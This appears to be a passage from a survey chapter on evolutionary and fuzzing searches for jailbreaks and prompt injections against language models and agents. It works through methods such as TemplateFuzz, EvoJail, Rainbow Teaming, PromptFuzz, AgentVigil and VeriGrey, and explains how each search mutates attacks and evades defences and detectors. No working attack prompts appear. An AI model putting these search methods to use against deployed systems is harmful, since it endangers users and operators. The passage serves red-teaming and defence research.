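Shen and colleagues' own program, TemplateFuzz, changes the chat template and leaves the harmful question alone. The chat template is the fixed formatting that software puts around a conversation to mark where each message begins and who wrote it. Anyone who runs an open model can edit it.

Each search starts from the model's normal chat template, which almost never produces a jailbreak. The mutator, DeepSeek-Chat, proposes replacements for five kinds of element, guided by three examples of each that the researchers wrote. Crude formatting changes can make a model repeat itself, so the program also tests each template on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on these questions makes up 80% of the fitness score, and jailbreak success makes up 20%.

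After 100 templates per model, the best one succeeded on an average of 90.5% of questions across the twelve models, and the best five together on 98.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 1%. When Shen and colleagues tested a version on Llama 2 that chose at random, the best template's success rate fell from 95.6% to 74.0%. As with GPTFuzzer, guided selection clearly helped even though a language model wrote the changes.

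These results are less alarming than they look, because anyone who can edit an open model's chat template also has its weights and could retrain it not to refuse. On five commercial models, an adapted version of the attack succeeded on 80% to 100% of 100 questions, including 89% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, when a question counted as a success if any of the best five templates worked. Those figures may be too high, because the program's rule-based judge wrongly accepted 8% of failed attempts in a separate check. If its errors were independent, it would report a success on about a third of the questions for which all five templates had failed.

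### Evolving ciphers

*Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoJail, which evolves short programs instead of sentences. Each program contains one function that scrambles a harmful question and another that the target model is supposed to use to unscramble it. The search starts from five simple human-designed schemes. DeepSeek-V3 mutates and combines the programs, and it receives a label for each parent showing whether that parent did better or worse than its own parents.

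Random edits would suit this task poorly, since nearly all of them would stop the code from running or leave the question permanently scrambled. DeepSeek-V3 makes such mistakes too, so EvoJail tests whether the second function undoes the first and has the model try up to ten times to repair a pair that fails. The paper's example pair would fail this test because its two functions reverse different groups of words. EvoJail sometimes keeps such pairs if the code still runs.

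Each search ran for 20 generations with a population of ten, selecting for both attack success and fluent replies, with fluency measured by perplexity. Hong and colleagues combined the two aims into one number, hypervolume, which is larger when a set of candidates offers better compromises between them. EvoJail had the highest hypervolume in 15 of 18 tests on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 nano, with ten questions in each test. Because hypervolume reflects fluency as well as attack success, programs that select for fluent replies have an advantage over those that don't. On questions that weren't part of the search, a fixed, human-designed attack did slightly better than EvoJail against GPT-4.1 nano.

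DeepSeek-V3 was again the judge, and it may have counted too many replies as successes. One reply that the paper presents as a success answers a question about bullying with general remarks about phishing.

### Is the mutator blind?

Hong and colleagues call their operators "semantics-aware" and contrast them with blind random changes. Whether that contrast is fair depends on how much information a mutator must have before its changes no longer count as blind.

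The mutator is arguably still blind, because it can't predict which rewrite will get past the target. Yu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tested an earlier method, Masterkey, by having ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times without any feedback. The rewrites did about as well as the human-written templates. In terms of Price's equation, mutation changed the average template very little, and GPTFuzzer's gains came from finding and keeping the unusually good ones. The results on seed choice support the same view. If the mutator could predict what would work, it could improve almost any template and the choice of starting template would hardly matter, but in practice that choice mattered a lot.

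One counterargument is that a language model draws its proposals from a distribution that successful attacks have already shaped. Twenty random tokens will almost never form a persuasive role-play scenario. Papillon's mutator wrote such scenarios, and it needed about 18 queries on average for the GPT-3.5 questions where role-play succeeded.

One success in 18 tries corresponds to a *v* of about 0.06 on Simonton's scale, which gives a rough idea of how informed the mutator was. This is blinder than Watson trying four arrangements of the DNA bases at 0.25 each, but far better than random text. The estimate is crude because it ignores questions on which no attempt succeeded and treats all the others as equally hard.

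The first argument shows that the mutator's proposals aren't certain to work, but that doesn't make the mutation blind, since an educated guess can also be wrong. Mutation is informed if its proposals lean towards things that work. A mutator instructed to use role-play makes such proposals, because people chose role-play after seeing it succeed. On this reading, the mutation in all four of the later programs is informed, though usually only weakly.

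It is less clear that the information comes from the mutator's training data. ChatGPT's main training data in 2023 ended in September 2021, more than a year before anyone jailbroke ChatGPT, so GPTFuzzer's mutator probably had little information about jailbreaks beyond the seed it was rewriting. Papillon's results also suggest that training data matters less than instructions. When Papillon replaced GPT-3.5 with Vicuna-7B or Guanaco-7B, two much smaller models, and kept the same two strategies, the success rate on GPT-4 stayed at 80%, and on Gemini-Pro it fell only from 82% to 76% and 74%. The training data of more recent mutators could include far more about jailbreaks, but none of these papers compares a mutator trained on such text with one that wasn't.

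TurboFuzzLLM provides the best evidence that giving the mutator information helps. One of its new mutations gives the mutator a template that has done well in the current search, along with the original it descends from, and has it make the same kind of change to another template. Without this mutation, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 98% to 61%. The information came from the program's own earlier trials, much as EvadeML reused mutations that had worked on other files.

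EvoJail's labels should help in the same way, but Hong and colleagues did not test this. They could shuffle the labels, so that DeepSeek-V3 was misinformed about which parents had improved, and measure how much worse the search became.

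## Evolving many different attacks at once (Rainbow Teaming)

GPTFuzzer's search could get stuck on the descendants of one early success, as can any program that breeds from its best candidates. This matters for red teaming, the practice of testing a system by attacking it, because a developer who receives a hundred wordings of one trick can fix that trick and still know nothing about the others. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by keeping the best attack of each of a hundred kinds.

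### How one idea takes over

Suppose a population contains ten kinds of prompt in equal numbers, and one kind leaves twice as many offspring as each of the others. After *t* generations, the favoured kind's share of the population is

$$\frac{2^t}{2^t+9}.$$

It starts at 10%, reaches 78% after five generations and passes 99% after ten. One kind can take over without being better than the others, because some lines in a small population die out by chance in every generation. Unless new lines are added, every candidate will eventually descend from the same ancestor.

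This also slows the search, because selection makes little difference once the candidates are nearly identical. Further progress then has to come from new mutations of a single idea.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, observe that evolutionary searches still tend to settle early on one or a few solutions, despite long-standing countermeasures such as raising the mutation rate when progress stalls. An algorithm called Novelty Search selects only for being different, but it works poorly when there are very many ways to be different. BlackDAN keeps a range of compromises between two aims, but Dong and colleagues point out that candidates can strike different compromises without behaving differently.

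### One place for each kind

Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of candidates that are each good and differ from one another. The best-known version is Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites algorithm. The user chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. In one of their examples, the score is a robot's speed and the features are its height and weight, so each cell holds the fastest robot found so far within a particular range of heights and weights.

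The program places some random candidates in the grid. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the candidate there, and measures the offspring's features and score. The features determine the offspring's cell. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the program puts the offspring there; otherwise, it discards the offspring.

A grid with four cells is enough to show why this can help. Suppose a prompt is either short or long and either formal or casual, and the four kinds score as follows out of ten:

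| | Formal | Casual |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 2 |
| Long | 3 | 9 |

Each mutation changes one feature, chosen at random, and the search starts with the short formal prompt. Making the prompt casual lowers the score to 2, and making it long lowers it to 3. A program that keeps only its best candidate rejects both changes, so it never reaches the prompt that scores 9.

MAP-Elites keeps the short casual prompt despite its score of 2, because its cell is empty. A comparison with the stronger short formal prompt would have eliminated it. When the program later picks this weak prompt as a parent and lengthens it, the score rises to 9. Finding the long casual prompt takes 4.5 mutations on average.

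Mouret and Clune call this movement between cells "goal switching". They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches did. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), which Mouret co-wrote, suggests that this is because the best solutions of different kinds tend to have a lot in common, so a good candidate from one cell may be a better starting point for another cell than a random candidate.

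### A hundred kinds of jailbreak

Rainbow Teaming's grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play and slang. Samvelyan and colleagues made two main changes to MAP-Elites.

The first is that the program decides where an offspring will go before creating it. It picks a parent at random, and it picks a destination cell with a preference for cells whose current prompts do badly. The mutator model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. The prompts then don't have to be sorted by a classifier, which might make mistakes. But the program files each prompt under the intended style without checking that the rewrite matches it.

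The second change is that a comparison determines whether a new prompt replaces the current one in its cell. A judge, also Llama 2 70B, reads the target's replies to both prompts and picks the more harmful reply. It repeats the comparison with the order swapped, since such judges can favour whichever reply comes first, and the majority verdict decides.

Samvelyan and colleagues tried replacing the judge with the probability, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard, that a reply was unsafe. Llama Guard rated the resulting prompts as more effective than those found with the judge, but GPT-4, which was not used in the search, rated them as less effective. The search had apparently favoured prompts that exploited Llama Guard's mistakes. Many cells also stopped improving because no new prompt could beat one that already scored close to the maximum of 1, whereas the judge could still choose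 the more harmful of two harmful replies.

### What 92% means

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the grid as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% as successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The rate was at least 90% for the larger versions of Llama 2. Each round usually handled a batch of 16 prompts, so a run produced roughly 32,000 candidates for 100 cells.

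The automated judges seem reasonably reliable here. Four of the researchers labelled 100 replies and rated 70% of them unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 81% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with one another (83%).

However, the 92% figure isn't comparable with AutoDAN's or GPTFuzzer's success rates, because Rainbow Teaming generates its own requests. GPTFuzzer had to get answers to particular questions, whereas Rainbow Teaming can fill a fraud cell with any request about fraud that produces an unsafe reply, and some requests produce one much more easily than others.

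A second experiment removed this freedom by requiring prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a standard collection. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and allowed four replies to each. They succeeded on 7 behaviours according to the benchmark's own classifier and 41 according to Llama Guard. PAIR, an attack in which a language model revises a prompt after seeing the target's replies, succeeded on 1 and 11 respectively, with the same mutator and twice as many prompts. Rainbow Teaming did clearly better than PAIR, but its success rate was far below 92% by either measure. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their undirected search is less likely to find a prompt for one particular harm.

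### What breeding added

Samvelyan and colleagues compared similar programs with and without inheritance on Llama 2 7B, a comparison missing from the random searches described earlier. One version wrote every new prompt from scratch but still kept the best one in each cell. Another made new prompts only from earlier ones in the same cell. The full program did better than both, so it benefited from reusing earlier prompts and from moving them between categories.

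"Rainbow Teaming" gives exact figures for a harmless version of the task, which looked for trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answered worse than the 70B version. The program filled 97% of the grid with an average fitness of 0.91 out of 1 when it used inheritance, and 90% with an average of 0.79 when it didn't. Inheritance helped, but a capable mutator that started afresh each time achieved most of the result. Papillon showed the same pattern against GPT-3.5.

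### Diversity along known lines

Unlike AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, Rainbow Teaming didn't start from human-written jailbreaks. But the researchers chose all twenty categories and wrote examples of each attack style for the mutator to follow, which left the program to find wordings that worked. The grid has no cell for a new kind of jailbreak, so one can survive only if the program happens to assign it an existing label and it beats the prompt already in that cell. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that future programs could discover categories automatically.

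Even a full grid can contain many copies of one idea. The program normally discards rewrites that share too many words and phrases with their parent, which removes about 24% of them. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched this filter off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but overlap between the prompts, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A file-compression program shrank the filtered prompts about threefold and the unfiltered ones more than sixfold, because repeated text takes less space to store. Without the filter, effective prompts had spread from cell to cell with only small changes, so the grid's hundred cells held far fewer than a hundred ideas.

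### Retraining on the evolved prompts

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the attacks to make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, producing 1,500 prompts, and had Llama 2 70B write refusals to the 1,200 prompts from 12 of those runs. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on these examples so that it would refuse in the same way.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success of 300 held-out prompts, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 0.3% |
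| Success of 300 held-out prompts, judged by Llama Guard | 95% | 0.7% |
| Success of PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| Success of a fresh Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics problems | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy on a test of general knowledge | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Helpfulness score out of 1 | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The held-out prompts came from the other three runs. The model hadn't trained on them, but the same program had evolved them against the same original model, so they probably resembled the training prompts. They were also fixed, while the fresh search could adapt to the retrained model and still found working attacks for 39% of the grid. A developer who tested only the held-out prompts would have thought the problem was almost solved.

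Retraining did little harm to normal use on these tests, although they may not show whether the model had begun refusing harmless questions that look like attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and retraining to help more but didn't run any. A later section covers retraining in general.

### Full grids and empty ones

Other researchers have since used similar grids on newer models, including in a search against published defences (described in a later section). *Manifold of Failure* (2026) used MAP-Elites to map three models. The program filled 63% of the grid for Llama-3-8B and found harmful replies in almost all of that area. It filled 72% for GPT-5-Mini, but none of the replies passed the threshold for harm. A different mutator or a longer search might have found some that did, so the paper overstates this result when it describes GPT-5-Mini as "uniformly safe".

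Empty cells are just as hard to interpret. Mouret and Clune warn that a cell may stay empty because no candidate fits it or because the search failed to find one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) sorted prompts by strategy, encoding and length, and filled only 36 of 216 cells.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a grid to train several language models as specialised attackers. They argue that counting shared words or comparing embeddings can miss important differences between prompts, such as differences in strategy. Their attackers covered about 28% more of the grid than the best earlier methods. Higher coverage is unsurprising, because the training rewarded attackers for matching the grid's categories, which came from Llama Guard's risk categories and an extended list of Rainbow Teaming's styles.

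### Letting the program form the groups

A program can avoid a fixed list of styles by measuring how much candidates differ. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) kept preset risk categories but, within each one, favoured attacks whose descriptions had embeddings far from those of their neighbours. The paper reports success rates of 94.3% against Qwen3-32B, 59.7% against GPT-5.4 and 35.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 159 requests from HarmBench. Against Claude, the program succeeded on 91% of cybercrime requests but on none in the chemical and biological category.

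Qiao and colleagues at Reinforce Labs credit the archive of varied attacks for their method's advantage over rival methods. They didn't test a version without the archive, so its contribution is unknown. They also set out to test whether the attacks were diverse, but they report only the number of strategies in the archive and some of their names.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, did measure diversity separately. Their program sorts prompts into species by similarity instead of using a grid, and usually picks parents by species so that one group doesn't take over. They compared two measures of similarity, the distance between embeddings and a language model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They also compared two ways of forming a species. A prompt can join if it is close enough to the species'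 best member, its leader, or if a chain of similar prompts connects it to the others.

Each version had ten runs of 2,000 prompts against Llama 3.1 8B, with OpenAI's moderation classifier as the main part of the fitness function. The table gives the median results.

| How the program formed species | Number of species | Average fitness of the best 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
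| Embeddings, by chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication, around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication, by chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | – | 0.60 |

The version with two species tied for the highest fitness, so keeping more groups didn't reliably produce better attacks. Results varied enough between runs that chains may have no real advantage over leaders. Shelar and Desell measured diversity with a different embedding model from the one that formed the species. By this measure, the best 50 prompts became more alike during the search in every version, and neither way of forming species consistently slowed the loss of diversity.

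The number of species was also a poor guide to their contents. In an earlier test on 3,139 prompts, chains based on implication linked so many unrelated prompts that 81% of the prompts in species were off-topic for their group, compared with under 2% for embeddings. A program that forms its own groups still needs a person to choose what counts as similar, and this choice can matter as much as a list of categories.

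The two versions tied on fitness, but the embedding version found a wider variety of prompts. Its highest-scoring results included 21 species covering 20 topics. The implication version's included 70 prompts outside any species, which covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were related to a single seed. A developer would learn much more from the embedding version's results, but couldn't tell that from the fitness scores alone.

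### Measuring what selection removed

The same narrowing happens without a population. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, and here the reward was 1 if an attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. Tava then had the model write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours and measured how far apart the attacks' embeddings were. The reward didn't use these embeddings.

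By the end of training, the three runs had kept 61% to 63% of the untrained model's diversity, while the success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level, so an early check would have missed the later loss. Tava didn't train a comparison model with a different reward, so some of the narrowing may have come from the training method rather than from rewarding only success.

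Tava compared only attacks aimed at the same behaviour. This avoids a flaw that *CoFiBreak* (2026) identifies in embedding distance, which doesn't separate the purpose of a request from the way the attacker makes it. Two prompts that use the same trick to ask about fraud and explosives may be far apart, while two that use unrelated tricks to ask about fraud may be close together. Shelar and Desell's measure has this flaw because it compares prompts across topics, so the decline they found could mean that the search lost topics, attack methods or both.

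Attackers can also be trained with a direct reward for diversity, but *AutoPI* (2026) cites a report that they tend to exploit flaws in such rewards, much as Rainbow Teaming's prompts exploited Llama Guard when it supplied the score. CoFiBreak rewards an attacker for covering more strategies on a fixed list and for varying the content of its attacks. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful strategies as the best rival. New strategies can't be added to the list during training, so the count leaves out any kind of attack that isn't already on it.

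## Fuzzing for prompt injection (PromptFuzz and AgentVigil)

GPTFuzzer needed a trained classifier to decide whether each reply was harmful, and the classifier was sometimes wrong. Prompt injection is easier to judge because a program can check whether an application revealed a secret or an agent took the action the attacker wanted. But the check usually returns only yes or no, which provides little information to guide a search. PromptFuzz and AgentVigil both adapted GPTFuzzer's loop to this problem, starting from attacks that people had already written.

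### Checking what the agent did

The most widely used test for agents is AgentDojo, published by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024. It simulates a bank, a travel service, a Slack workspace and an office with email and a calendar. Each test pairs an ordinary user request with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's text appears in material the agent will read. When the agent finishes, the benchmark inspects the simulated accounts to see whether, for example, money has moved. A judge that reads text could confuse a working attack with a reply in which the agent only hallucinates a tool call. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that inspecting the accounts separates the two.

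A clear test of whether an injection worked largely removes the false positives that threatened Best-of-N's results. Attackers can often run this test themselves, for example by checking their inbox for a document they wanted an agent to email them.

The drawback is that an attack counts as a failure whether the agent ignored the injection or almost obeyed it. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgentVigil* that such a sparse signal could reduce fuzzing to random search, as it did in the example of the panel of switches.

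Both programs get around this as GPTFuzzer does, by testing each template on many tasks and counting the successes. But a template that works on one task in fifty has an 82% chance of failing on all of ten sampled tasks, which gives it the same count as a template that never works. The search therefore needs seeds that already succeed occasionally.

### PromptFuzz

Jiahao Yu, who led the work on GPTFuzzer, also led *PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024), which took its targets from the online game Tensor Trust. Each player protects an account with instructions to a language model, placed before and after whatever a visitor types. The model should grant access only to visitors who enter a secret code. An attacker can either extract the code or make the model grant access without it. This is simpler than planting text in an email, because the attacker types straight into the application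 and only has to override its developer's instructions.

The oracle searches the reply for the code or the phrase that grants access. The code is strong evidence of success, but the phrase is weaker evidence because a refusal that quoted it would also count as a success.

PromptFuzz begins with a preparation stage, in which GPT-3.5 rewrites each of 80 attacks from the game's published data in five ways, using the same kinds of mutation as GPTFuzzer. PromptFuzz tests the results on 50 practice defences, which takes 20,000 queries. It then keeps the 50 seeds whose mutants did best, records which kinds of mutation worked most often, and saves the best mutants as examples.

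The second stage uses most of the budget and attacks 150 other defences. The program picks seeds with a tree search like GPTFuzzer's, favours the mutations that did well in preparation, and gives the mutator three of the saved examples. It also stops testing weak templates early. For example, if the best template so far has beaten 90 of the 150 defences, the program drops a new template as soon as it can no longer reach 45, and does not create further templates from it.

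The experiments targeted a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 and used up to 150,000 queries for each of the two tasks. The table gives the share of defences that the best single prompt beat, and the share that at least one prompt beat.

| Version | Extracting the code: best prompt | Extracting the code: any prompt | Gaining access: best prompt | Gaining access: any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds | 20.7% | 74.7% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
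| GPTFuzzer, adapted | 35.3% | 80.0% | 52.7% | 94.7% |
| PromptFuzz | 64.9% | 92.9% | 75.3% | 98.5% |
| Without ranking the seeds | 58.9% | 90.2% | 41.3% | 94.7% |
| Without examples for the mutator | 61.3% | 88.4% | 57.3% | 98.0% |
| Without dropping weak templates | 60.9% | 92.0% | 40.7% | 98.0% |

The search more than tripled the success of the best prompt on both tasks. Part of that rise may be overfitting, because the program selected its prompts on the same 150 defences used to measure their success. Suffixes from GCG, the gradient-based attack, beat at most 3.3% of the defences after transfer from open models.

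The parts of PromptFuzz evidently depend on one another, so the ablations can't show how much each contributes. For extracting the code, PromptFuzz leads GPTFuzzer by 30 points, but removing any one part lowers its score by 6 points or less. For gaining access, PromptFuzz does worse than GPTFuzzer when either seed ranking or early dropping is removed, even though GPTFuzzer has neither. Yu and colleagues say dropping weak templates matters because the tree search favours templates it has rarely tried, so a stream of weak new ones can use up the budget.

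PromptFuzz ranks a seed by how well its mutants do. This proved sensible, because some of the most successful prompts descended from seeds that rarely worked, and one lineage improved tenfold. In one case that Yu and colleagues examined, the mutations had added a strategy that the seed lacked.

They also ran the search on only the defences that had resisted all 80 seeds, 38 for extracting the code and 30 for gaining access. The best single prompt beat about a quarter of them on each task. At least one prompt beat 68% of the defences for the code and 97% of those for access, though these figures are higher because the search tried so many prompts. Mutation had clearly found attacks that weren't among the seeds.

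### Against human players and retrained models

In May 2024, the team spent two hours entering the ten best prompts into the live game by hand. They reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts. They broke into four of the other nine accounts in the top ten, but none of the top four.

This is useful evidence that the prompts work on defences that weren't used in the search, but weaker evidence that the program attacks better than people do. The game ranks accounts by their balance, which also depends on how long someone has played and how well they defend. The seeds also came from the game, so human players were competing against improved versions of attacks that other players had written.

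Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,940 examples, including some in which it resisted attacks from the game. After fine-tuning, the best seed beat fewer than 5% of the defences on either task. A new search still found prompts that beat more than 10%, and at least one prompt worked on more than 40%. The team ran this test only once because of the cost.

They also submitted the 20 best prompts from each search to two commercial detection services that had not been used in the search. The services caught at least 95% of the prompts evolved against the original model, but only 10% to 60% of those evolved against the retrained one. Yu and colleagues suggest that the harder target forced the search to find stealthier prompts. That may be right, but prompts from a single search often share an ancestor, so one family of inconspicuous prompts could account for much of the result.

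### AgentVigil

AgentVigil, which first circulated as AgentFuzzer, applies the same approach to agents. Its attacker can run the agent on tasks like the victim's but learns only whether each attack succeeded. Wang and colleagues collected seeds from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, rewrites the seeds in the same five ways.

The program scores a template on *T* sampled tasks by

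$$\text{score}=\frac{s+C\,n}{T},$$

where *s* is the number of tasks on which the template succeeds, *n* is the number of those that no earlier template had broken, and *C* sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that *C* is 1 and *T* is 20. A template that succeeds on 8 tasks, all broken before, scores 0.40. One that succeeds on only 5 tasks, 4 of them new, scores 0.45 and ranks higher. The bonus works like coverage in software fuzzing, since it rewards reaching somewhere new. It still gives no credit for coming close on any single task.

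To choose the next seed, the program adds a second bonus for templates with few descendants, much as GPTFuzzer does.

Against an agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini in AgentDojo, the benchmark's handcrafted prompts succeeded on 38% of tasks. AgentVigil's starting prompts succeeded on 63% before any search and 71% after it. On VWA-adv, a benchmark for web agents that work with both images and text, the corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 36%, 54% and 70%. The starting prompts therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement over the handcrafted prompts on AgentDojo and about half on VWA-adv.

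The ablations support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues started from the benchmark's prompts instead of their own collection, progress stopped after about four of the ten rounds. When they kept the collection but chose seeds at random, the search improved much more slowly. Seed selection therefore helped, but it had few chances to, because the program produced only 30 mutants on AgentDojo and 100 on VWA-adv, whereas PromptFuzz's budget was enough to test 1,000 templates in full.

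PromptFuzz's seeds look much weaker than AgentVigil's mostly because the two papers count success differently. AgentVigil's 63% includes every task on which any seed worked. By the same measure, PromptFuzz's seeds had already beaten 75% and 80% of the defences. In both cases, an attacker who can try a whole collection of prompts would get most of their successes from the seeds alone. The search helps far more when the attacker gets only one attempt, because it can produce a single prompt that works on many tasks or defences, whereas each seed worked on only a few.

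### New tasks and new models

Wang and colleagues tested the five highest-scoring templates from each search on tasks the search hadn't used, and counted a success if any of the five worked.

| Model | AgentDojo: handcrafted | AgentDojo: AgentVigil | VWA-adv: handcrafted | VWA-adv: AgentVigil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 65% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 43% | 29% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 44% | 59% |
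| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 51% | 42% |

The templates transferred well to new tasks on the model they had evolved against, which was o3-mini on AgentDojo and GPT-4o on VWA-adv. Transfer to other models was uneven, and the paper overstates it by calling it strong. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the evolved templates did worse than the handcrafted ones on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude was more vulnerable to simpler prompts, in which case the search had made the templates less effective against it.

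The templates had not evolved against any defence either. When the agent's software repeated the user's request after every tool call, their success rate on o3-mini fell from 71% to 12%, below the handcrafted prompts' 21%. A search aimed at the defence itself, the subject of the next section, might have done better.

### Getting more than yes or no

Several newer programs try to get a graded signal from failed attacks on an agent. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning instead of evolution, has a language model compare two failed attacks and pick the more promising one. This comparison guides the search, but it again relies on a judge that can be wrong.

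*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses the order in which an agent calls its tools as the fuzzer's counterpart to code coverage, because each new order is a new kind of behaviour. It keeps a failed injection if it made the agent call a new sequence of tools, and mutates it more often if that sequence also includes a new tool or a new transition between tools. Its mutator tailors the injected text to the task the user gave the agent.

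The researchers tested these two ideas separately on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, allowing 100 agent runs per user task. The table shows the share of the attacker's goals that the program achieved at least once.

| | Generic rewriting | Rewriting tailored to the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| Without tool-call feedback | 37.7% | 59.6% |
| With tool-call feedback | 44.0% | 70.7% |

Tailoring the text without feedback added 22 points, while feedback without tailoring added only 6. This suggests that a better-informed mutator helps more than a better feedback signal. Feedback mattered most for goals that the benchmark rates as hard, which often take many steps. Without it, VeriGrey's success rate on those goals fell from 43.3% to 21.6%.

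The 37.7% comes from a program that Zhang and colleagues wrote as a stand-in for AgentVigil, whose code wasn't available. The stand-in lacks AgentVigil's seed collection and seed selection method, so VeriGrey's 33-point lead is weak evidence of how it compares with the original. VeriGrey is also a tool for developers, who can log every tool call, while an outside attacker would usually see less.

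Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant that became popular in early 2026 and can install add-ons that anyone can publish. They took ten add-ons that security scanners had flagged as malicious. In their original form, only one got the assistant to do what the add-on's author wanted. After VeriGrey tried to improve each one in up to 20 runs, all ten worked with Kimi K2.5, nine with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with GPT-5.2.

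In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison with AgentVigil. Their program grades each result by whether the agent obeyed fully, obeyed partly, noticed the attack or ignored it. A language model then revises the text using the grade and a short account of what went wrong. The program's seeds draw on 27 strategies other researchers identified in a large public attack competition.

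On AgentDojo, with four models from 2026, AgentVigil raised the attack success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points over the benchmark's own prompts, and IterInject raised it by 6 to 15. AgentVigil was slightly ahead on one model, GLM-5.1. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the two were nearly level on two models and IterInject was clearly ahead on the others. Richer feedback seems to help, but by less than one might expect from VeriGrey's results.

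IterInject also achieved five of nine goals against Claude Code, a commercial coding agent. The agent ran on MiniMax-M2.1 instead of an Anthropic model, and the researchers had set it to approve every action automatically, so the result is weak evidence of how vulnerable the product is as most people use it.

Chen and colleagues most clearly separate the effect of the seeds from that of the search. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on the InjecAgent tasks in which the attacker wants the agent to take a harmful action. The plain instruction never worked. Revising it with feedback succeeded on 18.3% of tasks, and using the seeds without revision succeeded on 24.2%. Using both succeeded on 66.7%, far more than the two separate gains combined (42.5%). Most of the success on these tasks therefore depended on both the seeds and the search, since it came from revising attacks that were already well disguised.

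## Evolutionary search against published defences (The Attacker Moves Second)

Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut AgentVigil's success rate from 71% to 12%, but its prompts hadn't been evolved against that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an evolutionary search against the same defence, which they call Prompt Sandwiching. The search succeeded in 95% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different model from the one in the AgentVigil test.

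The Attacker Moves Second tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including Prompt Sandwiching. The 14 researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, broke all 12. Their attacks had a success rate above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the designers had reported rates near zero.

The researchers attacked twelve defences using gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also ran a competition for human attackers. They used evolutionary search on eight of the defences, with AgentDojo as the benchmark, and mainly reinforcement learning on the other four.

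### Why the defences had looked strong

Designers usually test a defence on attacks that other people wrote earlier and that do not change in response to the defence. Those prompts worked on some model when they were published, but the designer may since have trained the defence on them or on similar prompts. A low success rate may then show only that the defence recognises familiar text. This overfitting is more serious here than in most of machine learning, where a system that handles only familiar cases still has some use, because an attacker has no reason to stick to familiar prompts.

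Some designers had also tried automated attacks such as GCG, but with little compute and without adapting them to the defence. Research on image classifiers had the same problem, and for about a decade variants of known attacks kept breaking defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image classifiers was ten years ago.

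*The Attacker Moves Second* shows another way a static test can mislead. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would get a perfect score. The evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the same undefended model.

### A search with a critic

The program adapts OpenEvolve, an open-source version of a Google DeepMind system that evolves code. It keeps its candidates in several separate populations, each with a MAP-Elites grid whose cells represent different lengths and degrees of diversity. In each round, it gives a mutator model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, some high-scoring and some random earlier injections, along with their scores and an account of what happened. The mutator writes new injections, and the program tries them on the agent. The tests used 80 scenarios from three of AgentDojo's four settings, and each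 search could make up to 800 queries.

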